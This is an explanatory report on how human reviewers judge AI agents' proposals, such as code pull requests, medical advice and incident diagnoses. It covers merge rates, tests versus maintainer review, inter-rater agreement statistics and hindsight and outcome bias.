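Software projects have far more data on people reading changes. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a contributor proposes a change as a pull request, and a project maintainer reads it and decides whether to merge it into the code. Many companies now manage infrastructure similarly. They describe their servers, networks and permissions in text files, a practice called infrastructure as code, and a tool such as Terraform sets these up from the files. A pull request to these files is an untaken action until someone merges and applies it.

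For *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026) collected 349,156 such pull requests from January 2025 to May 2026. Some came openly from AI agents. Others came mostly from developers' accounts, but their commits (the saved steps of the change) contained traces of an agent. The last column of the table compares pull requests within the same project and adjusts for their size, tool and date.

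| Source of the pull request | Number | Share merged | Difference from human pull requests in the same project |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no trace of an agent | 199,343 | 78.9% | – |
| Agents, visible only in the commits | 27,842 | 87.4% | 4.0 points lower |
| Agents, openly | 10,779 | 76.3% | 10.4 points lower |
| Simple automation bots | 111,192 | 51.8% | 29.9 points lower |

Agents that are visible only in the commits seem to outperform humans on overall merge rate, but their merge rate is slightly lower than that of humans in the same projects. This is because these agents work mostly in projects that merge a larger share of pull requests from everyone. Maintainers there merged 86.2% of human pull requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. Anyone who treated the overall merge rate as a measure of correctness would wrongly rank these agents above humans.

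Merge rates also seem to depend on who submits the change. For GitHub's Copilot agent, maintainers merged 86.6% of pull requests when a developer submitted the agent's work and 70.3% when the agent submitted it. Developers may be discarding the agent's worst attempts before anyone else sees them, or maintainers may be harder on work that is openly from an agent. The data can't show which explanation is right.

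A pull request closed without merging is even harder to interpret than a merged one. Among unmerged pull requests openly written by agents, Barrak and colleagues estimate that maintainers explicitly rejected only about 6%, while about 75% were closed for no clear reason. Most of the unmerged bot requests had been replaced by newer versions. Of 60 unmerged agent pull requests examined more closely, 16 were never meant to be merged. A company that used unmerged pull requests as examples of wrong proposals would therefore be relying largely on requests closed for housekeeping reasons.

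Barrak and colleagues also checked one aspect of quality independently of the maintainers. They matched agent pull requests with human ones from the same project and ran a detector for six patterns that tend to waste resources or make a system harder to manage. The most common was a configuration that did not use shared storage for Terraform's record of what it had built. At least one pattern appeared in 10.4% of agent pull requests and 10.3% of human ones. Among pairs in which maintainers had merged both pull requests, the figures were still 8.9% and 8.8%.

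Review therefore seems to have filtered out few of these patterns. The maintainers may have missed them or not minded them. In a quarter of the confirmed cases they examined, the researchers found a reason for the choice in the code or the project. The study did not follow the merged changes into operation, so it can't show how many caused an outage. Barrak and colleagues acknowledge that merging measures acceptance, not quality.

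### Maintainers and tests disagree

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared reviewers' judgments of code with the results of automated tests. For its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 patches that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade solutions to real software problems. The maintainers could read each patch but could not run the project's tests, and they did not know whether a person or an AI had written it.

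METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. If the original merge proves that a patch was good, this is an estimate of s, and reviewers turned down about a third of the good patches. Reviewers probably reject fewer good patches in normal work, because these maintainers were working without their usual tools on old versions of the code, and a project's standards can change. Most of their objections also seem to have been fairly small. On average, they judged these patches to be about 90% of the way to something they would merge.

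METR adjusted each model's score by dividing the share of its patches that maintainers accepted by the 68%, so a model with 34% accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The adjusted score is easy to mistake for the share of patches that are good. In the formula above, it equals p only if f is zero, meaning that maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accepted 10% of bad ones, an approval rate of 34% would put p at

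(0.34 − 0.10) / (0.68 − 0.10) = 41%

The study does not estimate f. This omission matters to a company that wants to use reviewers' approvals to estimate an agent's success rate. It does not undermine the study's main result, because a positive f would make the models look even worse.

The maintainers rejected some patches only for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They found that others did not solve the problem or broke something else, despite passing every test. These findings are also judgements made by reading, and some may be wrong. But they fit with the limits of tests, which check only the cases that somebody thought of in advance.

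Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change. METR's maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. The number may be low because the makers of SWE-bench Verified had already screened out many of the unfair tests.

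The exact figures are dated, since the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. They may also be optimistic for infrastructure changes. The human patches in METR's sample changed about 17 lines on average, in software libraries whose behaviour a maintainer can largely work out from the code. The effect of a change to a running service depends much more on things that don't appear in the text a reviewer reads.

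### Turning a reviewer's standards into a test

The software company Cognition has tried to combine the two kinds of check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote down what they would require of a change before merging it. The maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any requirement classed as a blocker scores zero. The other requirements affect the score but would not stop a merge.

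The grading uses ordinary tests to check behaviour, and a separate check to limit which files the agent may touch and how much it may change. Tests the agent writes have to fail on the original, faulty code, because a test that passes there has not detected the fault. A language model grades qualities that are hard to test mechanically, such as readability.

One task asks for a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly used the function for only the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The output was correct, but only because the new function and the old method send text to the same place. A later change to the function could split the warning in two, and the maintainer had made this a blocker. Testing the program's current behaviour would not have revealed the problem, but a reader who knows how the code is likely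 to change can see it at once.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) added more blockers and larger tasks. It puts more weight on thoroughness, such as whether an agent told about a bug in one place also fixes the same bug elsewhere. At launch, the best model in Cognition's comparison, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The scores are weighted, so 45.5% is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge.

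The new version also contains some evidence about what human reviewers miss. Many of the tasks come from changes that projects had already merged, and Cognition's checks often found overlooked edge cases in those changes. In one, an AI agent found a security vulnerability, which Cognition reported to the project after a person confirmed it. In 80% of tasks, the benchmark's model answer differs from the merged change. Cognition may have altered some answers for reasons other than faults, such as a wider task, so the share of merged changes that were faulty may be below 80%. But maintainers approved at least some faulty changes, so f is not zero.

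### Measuring reviewers with known cases

A company could estimate f by planting faults. Lu and colleagues test their automated grader this way. Whoever writes a task acts as a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to get a deliberately wrong solution past the checks. They also write an unusual but valid solution to see whether the grader wrongly rejects it.

The same method would work on people. A company could mix 20 proposals with known faults into 200 real ones. If reviewers approved 8 of the 20, its estimate of f would be 0.4, although with so few cases the true figure could easily be from about 0.2 to 0.6. The estimate would also depend on which faults the company chose, because a reviewer who catches every misspelt server name may still miss a rollback that would make stored data unreadable.

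To estimate s, the company could borrow METR's idea of using actions that people had already taken. It could rewrite engineers' successful mitigations as if the agent had proposed them, remove the outcomes, and see how many the reviewers approved. The reviewers would have to be people who did not remember the incidents. The test would also mainly cover actions that engineers had thought of, but some of an agent's most valuable proposals may be ones that nobody on the team would have considered.

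### Doctors grading advice

In medicine, experts have graded an AI system's proposals alongside doctors' decisions in the same cases. *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of an online urgent-care clinic run by the American hospital group Cedars-Sinai and the company K Health. A patient first answers about 25 questions in a chat. K Health's system then suggests a diagnosis, prescriptions, tests and referrals, and a physician sees the patient by video.

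The physicians could read the suggestions by scrolling down, so this was not quite shadow mode. Nobody knows how often they read them. If they often followed the advice, the two sets of decisions would look more alike than in a silent trial.

The study covered 461 visits in June and July 2024. The AI system and the physician agreed on everything in 262 of them (56.8%). Four experienced physicians graded all 199 visits with a disagreement and a random 85 of the others. Two of them independently spent about 20 minutes on each case, reading the patient's answers and a transcript of the video visit. They rated the AI's and the physician's decisions as optimal, reasonable, inadequate or potentially harmful.

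| Graders' verdict, weighted to represent all 461 visits | AI system | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |
| Better than the other | 20.8% | 11.3% |

In the remaining 67.9% of visits, the graders gave the AI system's advice and the physician's equal grades. Scoring the AI system by how often it matched the physician would have counted all 199 disagreements against it, but the graders preferred its advice nearly twice as often as the physician's.

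There are reasons to be careful with this result. The graders knew which decisions came from the AI system. K Health paid for the study, and its employees took part in the grading. The study also left out 133 visits in which the system had low confidence about whether the patient needed emergency care and so withheld its other advice. These were probably some of the hardest cases to judge.

The graders' individual scores also varied more than the averages suggest. In 114 of the 199 visits with a disagreement, the first two graders were more than one grade apart on at least one set of decisions. For example, one might have called the AI system's advice optimal and the other inadequate. Another grader then joined them, and the three discussed the case before recording their final scores. Zeltzer and colleagues calculated their measure of agreement, which was high, from these final scores.

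The comparison was slightly uneven, but it is hard to say which side benefited. The graders read the video transcript, which the AI system never saw, so they could mark the AI down for missing something the patient mentioned only to the physician. But "optimal" required following clinical guidelines, which may have helped the AI because K Health had built guideline-based rules into it.

Nobody checked what happened to the patients afterwards, so the ratings are evidence that the advice was sound by the standards of experienced doctors. For some decisions, that is nearly enough to judge whether the advice was correct. For example, the grading instructions list prescribing antibiotics for a viral condition as inadequate care. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, so if the diagnosis is right, a grader doesn't need to know what happened to the patient. But a grader who doesn't know how an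 illness developed will find it much harder to judge whether a patient with ambiguous symptoms should have gone to an emergency department. The later trial in Kenya showed that better-rated decisions don't always lead to measurably better outcomes.

### What the text of a proposal leaves out

Some infrastructure proposals also contain errors that a careful reader, or even a simple program, can find in the text. Barrak and colleagues used a detector that worked only from the text of configurations. Two of the researchers checked 116 of its findings by hand, and 114 were right. Language models reading the text could also tell fairly reliably whether a change gave someone broader permissions. The researchers were less confident about labels for changes that might destroy stored data, because their main validation sample contained only three examples.

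Other proposals depend on the state of the system when the change is made, and even a detailed recording captures only part of that state. *Diviner* describes saving the data its agent saw during an incident and replaying it to compare new versions of the agent. It warns that the replay can't reproduce live permissions, rate limits, concurrent processes, or the timing between systems. Someone reading a written proposal usually has even less information than the replay provides.

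A reviewer also depends on the agent's account of what it saw. If the agent writes that it found no database errors, the database may have been healthy, or the search may have failed and returned nothing. *Diviner* distinguishes these cases and counts only a valid search as evidence. A company that asks people to review proposals could help them make the same distinction by attaching the original queries and their results, with the time of each.

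Whether a proposal is correct also depends on when it is made. In the checkout incident, a rollback proposed two minutes after the alert might have saved thousands of payments. The same rollback proposed after twenty-five minutes, when errors had already fallen, might only have removed the other improvements in the release. A reviewer who sees only the words "roll back to the previous version" would give both proposals the same verdict.

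The table gives examples of what a reviewer could and could not determine by reading a change. The examples are inferred from how these changes work, and nobody has tested reviewers on such a list.

| Proposed change | What the text can settle | What the reviewer would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Open a customer database to the whole internet | The change breaks any sensible access policy | Very little |
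| Delete a storage volume | Which volume would disappear, if a dry run is attached | Whether anything still uses it and whether the backup works |
| Roll back the checkout release | Which code would return | Whether the old version can read the current data |
| Restart every server at once | Users would lose their connections | How many users are connected and whether the service can cope when they all return |
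| Remove a third of the servers | How many would remain | The load at the busiest hour and how the service behaves near its limit |

Reviewers can generally show from the text that a proposal is wrong more easily than they can show that it is right. One clear fault is enough to reject it, while approval assumes that there is no hidden dependency, unusual load or other change under way. METR's results show that rejections can also be unreliable, especially when they rest on taste. A rejection is much more convincing if the reviewer names a specific fault that someone else can check.

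Reviewers should therefore be able to answer "can't tell" and name the missing fact. In the checkout incident, a reviewer judging the rollback might need to know whether the release changed the format of the stored data, which another engineer could probably look up in a few minutes. If the form offers only "correct" and "incorrect", a reviewer who can't tell has to guess, and the company can't distinguish that guess from a verdict that the text supports.

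## Why reviewers disagree and how disagreement is measured

A company that has no results to check its reviewers' verdicts against can still compare the verdicts with each other. If two engineers independently review the checkout rollback and reach opposite verdicts, either one of them is wrong or they are answering different questions. Inter-rater agreement, the extent to which independent reviewers give the same verdict on the same case, takes little effort to measure but is easy to misread.

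The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two reviewers give the same verdict. It can be high even if neither reviewer reads the proposals. If each rejects a random tenth of them, they will both approve 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

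The expected agreement is how often the two reviewers would agree if each gave verdicts at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance, as the careless reviewers do.

Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad proposals. Suppose two reviewers are each right about 95% of proposals and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 90.5% of proposals, whatever the mix. If half of the proposals are good, their kappa is 0.81. If 95% are good, it falls to 0.45, because two people who approve nearly everything would often agree by chance.

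Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but estimates the expected agreement differently. It assumes that reviewers guess only in some cases, and that a lopsided spread of verdicts is a sign of little guessing. With two possible verdicts, the expected agreement is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of all verdicts that are approvals. With q possible grades, it is the sum of p × (1 − p) over the grades, divided by q − 1, where p is the share of verdicts that give each grade.

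| Reviewers | Percentage agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless: each rejects a random tenth | 82% | 0 | 0.78 |
| Careful, half of the proposals good | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Careful, 95% of the proposals good | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 |

Percentage agreement and AC1 both give the careless reviewers fairly high scores. Kappa gives them low scores, but it also scores the careful reviewers much lower when most proposals are good, although their skill hasn't changed. That low kappa is still informative, because when only 5% of proposals are bad, half of each careful reviewer's rejections are mistakes. A company that mainly wants to catch rare dangerous proposals should therefore take a low kappa seriously, but it shouldn't compare kappas from samples with very different shares of good proposals.

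### Two raters, ten faults

The gap between kappa and AC1 can be large. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an assistant that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes clusters. (Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines.) When an alert arrives, the assistant looks up written procedures and similar past incidents. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then requests data step by step, choosing each request based on the previous results. It can read logs, measurements and the state of the cluster, but it can't change anything. The software doesn't let it finish until it has gathered a minimum of evidence for that type of alert. The assistant then posts a report to the engineers' chat channel, giving a root cause, the evidence and a list of recommended fixes.

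The researchers injected ten faults into a test cluster. Three set off the same alert for different reasons: a program image that did not exist, a health check that always failed, and a command that gave a size in a format the program did not accept. ARGUS named the right cause of all ten faults, which the researchers could check because they had created them.

The two raters had no such answer key for the fixes, which they rated without running them. They independently graded each report on whether it named the specific fault, whether the evidence supported its claims, and whether an engineer could execute the fixes as written. Each grade was "fully met", "partially met" or "not met". The raters agreed on 25 of the 30 pairs of grades (83.3%). Kappa was only 0.36, which counts as "fair" agreement on the usual verbal scales, while AC1 was 0.81, which counts as "substantial".

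Rearranging the formula gives the expected agreement behind that kappa:

expected agreement = (0.833 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.74

It is this high because 85% of the grades were "fully met". Senja and colleagues do not publish the two raters' separate grades, but one simple possibility fits all their figures. If one rater gave the top grade to 27 cells and the other to 24, and all the other grades were "partially met", the expected agreement would be

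0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

In that case, at least one rater saw a problem in seven cells, and they agreed on only two of those. The expected agreement under AC1 is about 0.13, so the many cells where both raters saw nothing wrong raise the score much more.

With only 30 cells, a single rating can also change the kappa substantially. If the more generous rater had marked down one more of the cells that the other rater marked down, the kappa would have risen from 0.36 to 0.52.

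### What both raters missed

A practising engineer then settled the five disagreements. The engineer also lowered some grades on which both raters had agreed, four according to the study's text and five according to its table of scores.

One of these grades concerned the missing program image. ARGUS recommended a command that would look for the image in Amazon's registry, although it came from a different registry, Docker Hub. The command was complete and specific, as the grading rule required, and both raters gave it full marks. The engineer changed the grade to "not met". In another case, ARGUS told the responder to check the connection to Vault, a store for passwords and keys, although nothing in the evidence involved Vault.

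An engineer who does this work therefore disagreed with at least four of the 25 agreed grades (16%). No statistic calculated from the two raters' grades could have revealed this, because each of these cells counted as an agreement. High agreement shows that the raters applied the rule in the same way, but both can still be wrong. The engineer may have made mistakes too, since this was one person's opinion and the study didn't test the fixes.

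After these changes, the reports had the following grades:

| | Fully met | Partially met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the specific fault | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Evidence supports the claims | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Fixes can be executed as written | 7 | 1 | 2 |

Senja and colleagues conclude that ARGUS is reliable at diagnosis and less reliable at recommending fixes. The grades alone only weakly support this, since the fixes received as many top marks as the evidence did, and each scenario ran only once. The interviews support it more clearly. The researchers showed reports to six on-call engineers at the partner company, and all six questioned the recommended fixes in particular. One said, "If it did not include recommended fixes, I would fully trust it". But this is evidence about trust, and engineers may distrust a correct fix because a wrong fix would do more harm than a wrong diagnosis.

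### Why two engineers disagree about one rollback

Suppose one reviewer approves the agent's rollback in the checkout incident and another rejects it. They may be applying different standards of correctness, with one judging whether the rollback was sound at the time and the other whether it would have ended the errors.

The six engineers were similarly divided over the confidence label on ARGUS's reports. Software calculates the label from the share of data requests that succeeded and the number of background sources that contributed. Two engineers found it useful, while three ignored it under stress or thought it harmful. According to Senja and colleagues, the engineers who dismissed it wanted to know whether the diagnosis was correct, which the label does not measure.

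The reviewers may also have different information. One may remember that the release changed the format of the stored data, while the other has only the agent's log. An engineer in the ARGUS interviews described a real incident in which the assistant correctly reported that the cluster could not fetch a program image. An automatic clean-up rule had deleted the image, but ARGUS had no access to the system where the rule was set. Someone reading only the report would have had no reason to think it incomplete. These disagreements are often the easiest to resolve, because the company can give both reviewers the same facts.

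Reviewers with the same facts can still differ in how much risk they accept. Both might think the rollback had a 90% chance of ending the errors and a 10% chance of corrupting some orders. One considers that a reasonable gamble while payments are failing, and the other would never risk the orders. More evidence about the incident won't necessarily resolve their disagreement, because they already agree about what might happen. The company has to decide how much risk it will accept.

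Professional background may affect these preferences. *Peer review of the quality of care*, a study of medical reviews, found systematic differences between physicians and nurse practitioners, and between individual reviewers. Database engineers might likewise judge rollbacks more strictly than the people responsible for sales.

Other disagreements are about what would have happened. A reviewer who thinks the release leaked memory will expect the rollback to help more than a reviewer who blames a temporary network fault would. Reviewers can still disagree somewhat about the rollback's effect once the cause is clear from the memory graphs.

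Finally, reviewers can disagree with themselves. The same engineer may approve a rollback on Monday and reject an identical one on Friday, after reading about an outage that a rollback caused. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the same records of deceased patients twice and found more cases of harm from medical care the second time. A company could measure this by putting some old proposals back in the queue a few weeks later. A reviewer who often contradicts their own earlier verdicts is unlikely to agree much with a colleague.

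### Doctors reading case notes

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. After a patient dies, a hospital may ask a doctor who was not involved to read the case notes and judge whether better care would have prevented the death. The reviewer has to estimate the result of care that nobody gave, which is much like judging an agent's proposal.

Hayward and Hofer (2001) studied 111 deaths in seven American veterans' hospitals, using 383 reviews. A single review had a reliability of 0.34, according to the summary in *Ranking Hospitals Based on Preventable Hospital Death Rates* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2019). This means that about 34% of the variation in scores came from real differences between cases. The rest came from differences between reviewers and from each reviewer's own inconsistency.

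A later analysis of the American reviews put the figure lower. Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues (2016), in *Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals*, combined them with 653 reviews of 191 deaths in England and Wales, and separated the sources of variation in the scores:

| Source of variation | British reviews | American reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between the deaths | 27% | 23% |
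| Some reviewers being stricter than others | 14% | 17% |
| Everything else | 58% | 60% |

"Everything else" includes each reviewer's own inconsistency and differences in how particular reviewers react to particular cases. The study couldn't separate these because no one reviewed the same case twice. Still, the table suggests that adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers would remove only a small part of the disagreement.

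Noise in individual reviews also made preventable deaths look more common. About 9% of the reviews in each country called a death "probably" or "definitely" preventable. After the researchers removed the estimated effects of reviewers' strictness and inconsistency, fewer than 1% of deaths fell into those categories. A company that counts every "dangerous" verdict from a single reviewer could overstate the number of dangerous proposals in the same way. However, the researchers' correction treats the typical reviewer's opinion as the standard. If one careful reviewer noticed a real error that everyone else overlooked, the correction would tend to remove that finding too.

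Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, had 30 physicians read the same 319 reports of patients who did badly after leaving hospital and judge whether medical care had caused each problem. The median kappa between pairs of reviewers was 0.26, and individual pairs ranged from −0.07, slightly worse than chance, to 0.62. The share of cases in which a physician blamed medical care ranged from 7% to 68%. All 30 agreed that care was not to blame in seven cases, but they never all blamed it. The physicians' experience, country and past involvement in lawsuits did not explain the differences.

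These results are not unusual. Nine of the 23 studies in the 2019 review by Manaseki-Holland and colleagues reported the reliability of judgements about preventable deaths. The median reliability was 0.33 and the highest was 0.50. Reviewers can agree much better about what actually happened. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* found good reliability for whether medical care had harmed a patient, but only fair reliability for whether anyone could have prevented the harm.

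### How much extra reviewers help

Averaging the scores of several reviewers reduces the noise. The Spearman–Brown formula, which two psychologists published in 1910, gives the reliability of the average:

reliability of k reviewers = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reviewer. If r is 0.4, the average of six reviewers has a reliability of

6 × 0.4 / (1 + 5 × 0.4) = 2.4 / 3 = 0.8

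The number of reviewers rises quickly when each one is unreliable:

| Reliability of one reviewer | Reviewers needed for 0.8 | Reviewers needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 27 |
| 0.35 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |

According to the 2019 review, experts often recommend a level of 0.9 for decisions with serious consequences. Few companies would ask 17 engineers to review one rollback, and a verdict from one or two reviewers will usually be weak evidence about a difficult proposal.

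The formula assumes that the reviewers are about equally good and that their errors are independent. As the panel grows, its average gets closer to what the whole pool of similar reviewers would think. If everyone in that pool wrongly believes that the old version can read the new data, the average from a panel of 100 will be almost perfectly reliable but still wrong. Knowing how a case ended can also shift all the reviewers' judgments in the same direction, and none of the studies in the 2019 review hid the outcome from the reviewers.

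A company that wants only the agent's average success rate needs fewer reviews of each proposal. But if the same engineer judges every proposal, the result depends heavily on that engineer's strictness, and adding more proposals doesn't help. Assigning proposals at random to many reviewers makes the result depend less on any one of them. Having several people review some of the same proposals also lets the company measure how strict each reviewer is.

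Forster and colleagues used their 30 physicians' verdicts to estimate how many reviewers have to agree before a verdict is probably right. Their method, latent class analysis, assumes that medical care either did or did not cause each problem and that reviewers make independent errors. It then finds the error rates that best fit the pattern of verdicts. On average, the physicians blamed care in an estimated 64% of the cases where it was the cause and in 17% of the cases where it was not. With those rates, two reviewers can't establish with 95% certainty that care was to blame, even if both blame it. A panel of three can do so only if all three blame care, a panel of five if at least four do, and a panel of nine if at least five do.

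A company could use the same method on its engineers' verdicts to estimate s and f, the shares of working and failing proposals that they approve, without planting any faults, but it should treat the estimates with caution. In Forster's model, even if only 14 of the 30 physicians blame medical care, the probability that it was the cause is above 99%, because 14 false alarms would be very unlikely if each physician erred independently. That certainty is unjustified if an ambiguous case report could mislead many physicians in the same way. The model's estimates of accuracy are based entirely on agreement between physicians, with no record of the true causes to check them against.

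### Asking narrower questions

Reviewers are more likely to agree if they answer several specific questions than if they give one overall verdict. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, use this approach in a benchmark of 90 simulated failures. An AI judge receives the agent's diagnosis and a description of the fault that the researchers injected. It answers nine yes-or-no questions, three on each of these topics:

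- where the fault began, including whether the diagnosis confuses the origin with a component that failed as a result;
- what the fault was, including details such as the wrong port number;
- how far the fault spread, including whether the diagnosis blames components that had nothing to do with it.

A diagnosis passes if at least seven of the nine answers are favourable, so it can't pass if it fails every question on one topic.

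A human expert independently labelled 100 diagnoses. The standard judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on 95 of them, for a kappa of 0.90. The agreement expected by chance was therefore about 50%, so the sample must have contained roughly equal numbers of passes and failures, the mix most favourable to kappa. If the judge and the expert had each passed 90% of the diagnoses, the same 95% agreement would have produced a kappa of about 0.72.

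Two other AI judges, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, agreed with each other on 97 of 100 diagnoses, but GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert on only 85 and Kimi K2.5 on only 88. Since each verdict was either pass or fail, GPT-5.4 must have disagreed with the expert on the same 12 diagnoses as Kimi K2.5, plus three more. Otherwise, the two models would have differed from each other on more than three diagnoses.

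Clark and colleagues take the models' agreement as a sign that the verdict depends mainly on the checklist, not the choice of model. That may be right, but if the expert's labels are correct, the two models also made the same 12 mistakes. A company that used them to check each other would have found almost nothing wrong.

Such high agreement probably would not carry over to fixes. The judge in SREGym compares a diagnosis with a known cause, but a fix has no single right answer, because a rollback, a restart or a change of settings might each end the same incident. A checklist for a rollback could cover whether the proposal names the right service, whether the old version can read the current data, and whether the agent requested the necessary approval. Reviewers would probably agree on these more often than on whether the rollback was "correct", but a proposal could pass all three checks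 and still fail to stop the errors.

In SREGym, the agent carries out its fix in the test system, and software rather than a judge checks whether the fault is gone and the service has recovered. After a correct diagnosis, fixes worked 68–89% of the time, depending on the agent and on whether the test included unrelated disturbances. After a wrong diagnosis, they still worked 22–62% of the time, partly because the agents could see that the problem persisted and try again. A reliable verdict on the diagnosis therefore helps predict whether the fix will work, but it is a poor substitute for judging the fix directly.

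### Scales, discussion and the spread of opinion

Written definitions of each grade, or anchors, help reviewers apply the same standard. The ARGUS researchers fixed their raters' anchors before scoring began. But an anchor can also make reviewers agree on the wrong question. The command that searched the wrong registry got full marks because, under the anchor, raters judged whether an engineer could execute it. Senja and colleagues acknowledge that engineers in practice check each command before running it.

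A finer scale doesn't seem to help either. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues found that in the British and American reviews of hospital deaths, scores from 0 to 100 were no more reliable than five categories. They suggest asking reviewers how good the care was, instead of how likely it was that better care would have prevented the death. The equivalent question for the rollback would be how well the agent used the evidence it had. Engineers could probably answer that more confidently, but they would be judging whether the proposal was sound, and the company still wouldn't know whether the rollback would have worked.

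Training also has limits. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios*, researchers recruited 67 experienced doctors, gave them a day of training, written guidance and a structured form, and had an expert discuss every death that seemed avoidable. The doctors' judgments were still only moderately reliable.

Discussion can correct factual mistakes, such as a reviewer overlooking the release notes. It also makes the two reviewers agree more, which can make their verdicts seem more reliable than they are. Another pair might have reached the opposite verdict after discussion, and in hospital reviews, discussion has improved agreement within pairs much more than agreement between pairs. A company should therefore record each reviewer's verdict before any discussion and calculate agreement from those verdicts, which the K Health study did not do.

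In adjudication, a more experienced person decides disputed cases. This produces a single answer, but another adjudicator might have given a different one. Adjudication also usually covers only the cases reviewers disagreed on, so in the ARGUS study the wrong registry command would have kept its full marks. If the company also sent the adjudicator a random sample of agreed cases, without the earlier verdicts, it could estimate how often its reviewers agree on a wrong verdict.

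The company can also keep the individual verdicts instead of reducing them to one label. If five of six reviewers approve one rollback and three of six approve another, recording "approved" for the first and a tie-break for the second discards information about how uncertain each verdict is. The reviewers' reasons are also worth keeping, because they help show how to resolve a three–three split. A test might settle a disagreement over whether the old version can read the new data, but one over the risk of corrupting orders calls for a policy decision.

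## How knowing what happened changes the verdict

A reviewer who opens the checkout incident a week later usually learns that the engineer's restart seemed to work, and only then reads the agent's proposal to roll back. The agent could not have known how the restart would turn out, so the outcome should not normally affect whether the proposal was sound at the time. In experiments, people let knowledge of the outcome change their verdicts even when they agree that it shouldn't.

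Psychologists distinguish two such errors. Hindsight bias means judging an outcome to have been more foreseeable after learning that it happened. A reviewer who thinks the agent should have seen that a restart would be enough may be showing this bias. Outcome bias means rating the same decision, made with the same information, differently depending on how it turned out. A reviewer shows it by marking the rollback down because the restart worked, even while accepting that nobody could have foreseen that.

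### Separating the two biases

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes the experiment. People read scenarios and estimated the probability of each possible ending. Some were told how the scenario had ended and asked to estimate the probabilities that people who did not know would give. They gave the real ending a higher probability than those people actually did. Knowing the ending also changed which details of the scenario they rated as relevant. Similarly, after an outage, once people learn which of forty graphs showed the cause, the other thirty-nine probably no longer seem worth mentioning.

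Baron and Hershey tested whether an outcome affects how people rate a decision even when they are told the odds. In their first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). One case concerned a 55-year-old man with chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but it kills 8% of patients. His physician decided to operate. On average, the students rated this decision 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the two versions were otherwise identical.

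Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70 points. The students saw both versions of each case, and many said they remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, so the effect might have been larger if each student had seen only one version.

The researchers asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. The seven had still given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well. Four of the eight believed the outcome had not influenced them, but all four showed the same bias.

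### When the other option turned out well

Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to shadow mode, because it also varied the result of the option the decision-maker turned down. Forty students rated choices between simple gambles. In one set, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300, and he would learn the gamble's result either way.

| What the man chose | Result of the gamble | Average rating of his choice (−30 to 30) |
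|---|---|---|
| The gamble | Won $300 | 7.5 |
| The gamble | Won nothing | −6.5 |
| The certain $200 | Would have won $300 | 9.3 |
| The certain $200 | Would have won nothing | 15.1 |

In the last two rows, the man made the same choice with the same information and received the same $200. The students rated his choice higher when the gamble he had avoided would have lost. Across all choices of this kind, the difference averaged 5.0 points, about half the 9.9-point effect of the decision-maker's actual result.

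The agent in the checkout incident is in a similar position to the man who took the $200. It picked the rollback, and the reviewer then learns that the restart worked. If the reviewer judges as the students did, they will rate the rollback lower than if the restart had failed. The effect could well be larger than in the experiment, because the students knew what the man's own choice had paid, while a shadow-mode reviewer has no result for the rollback and may rely more on the restart's.

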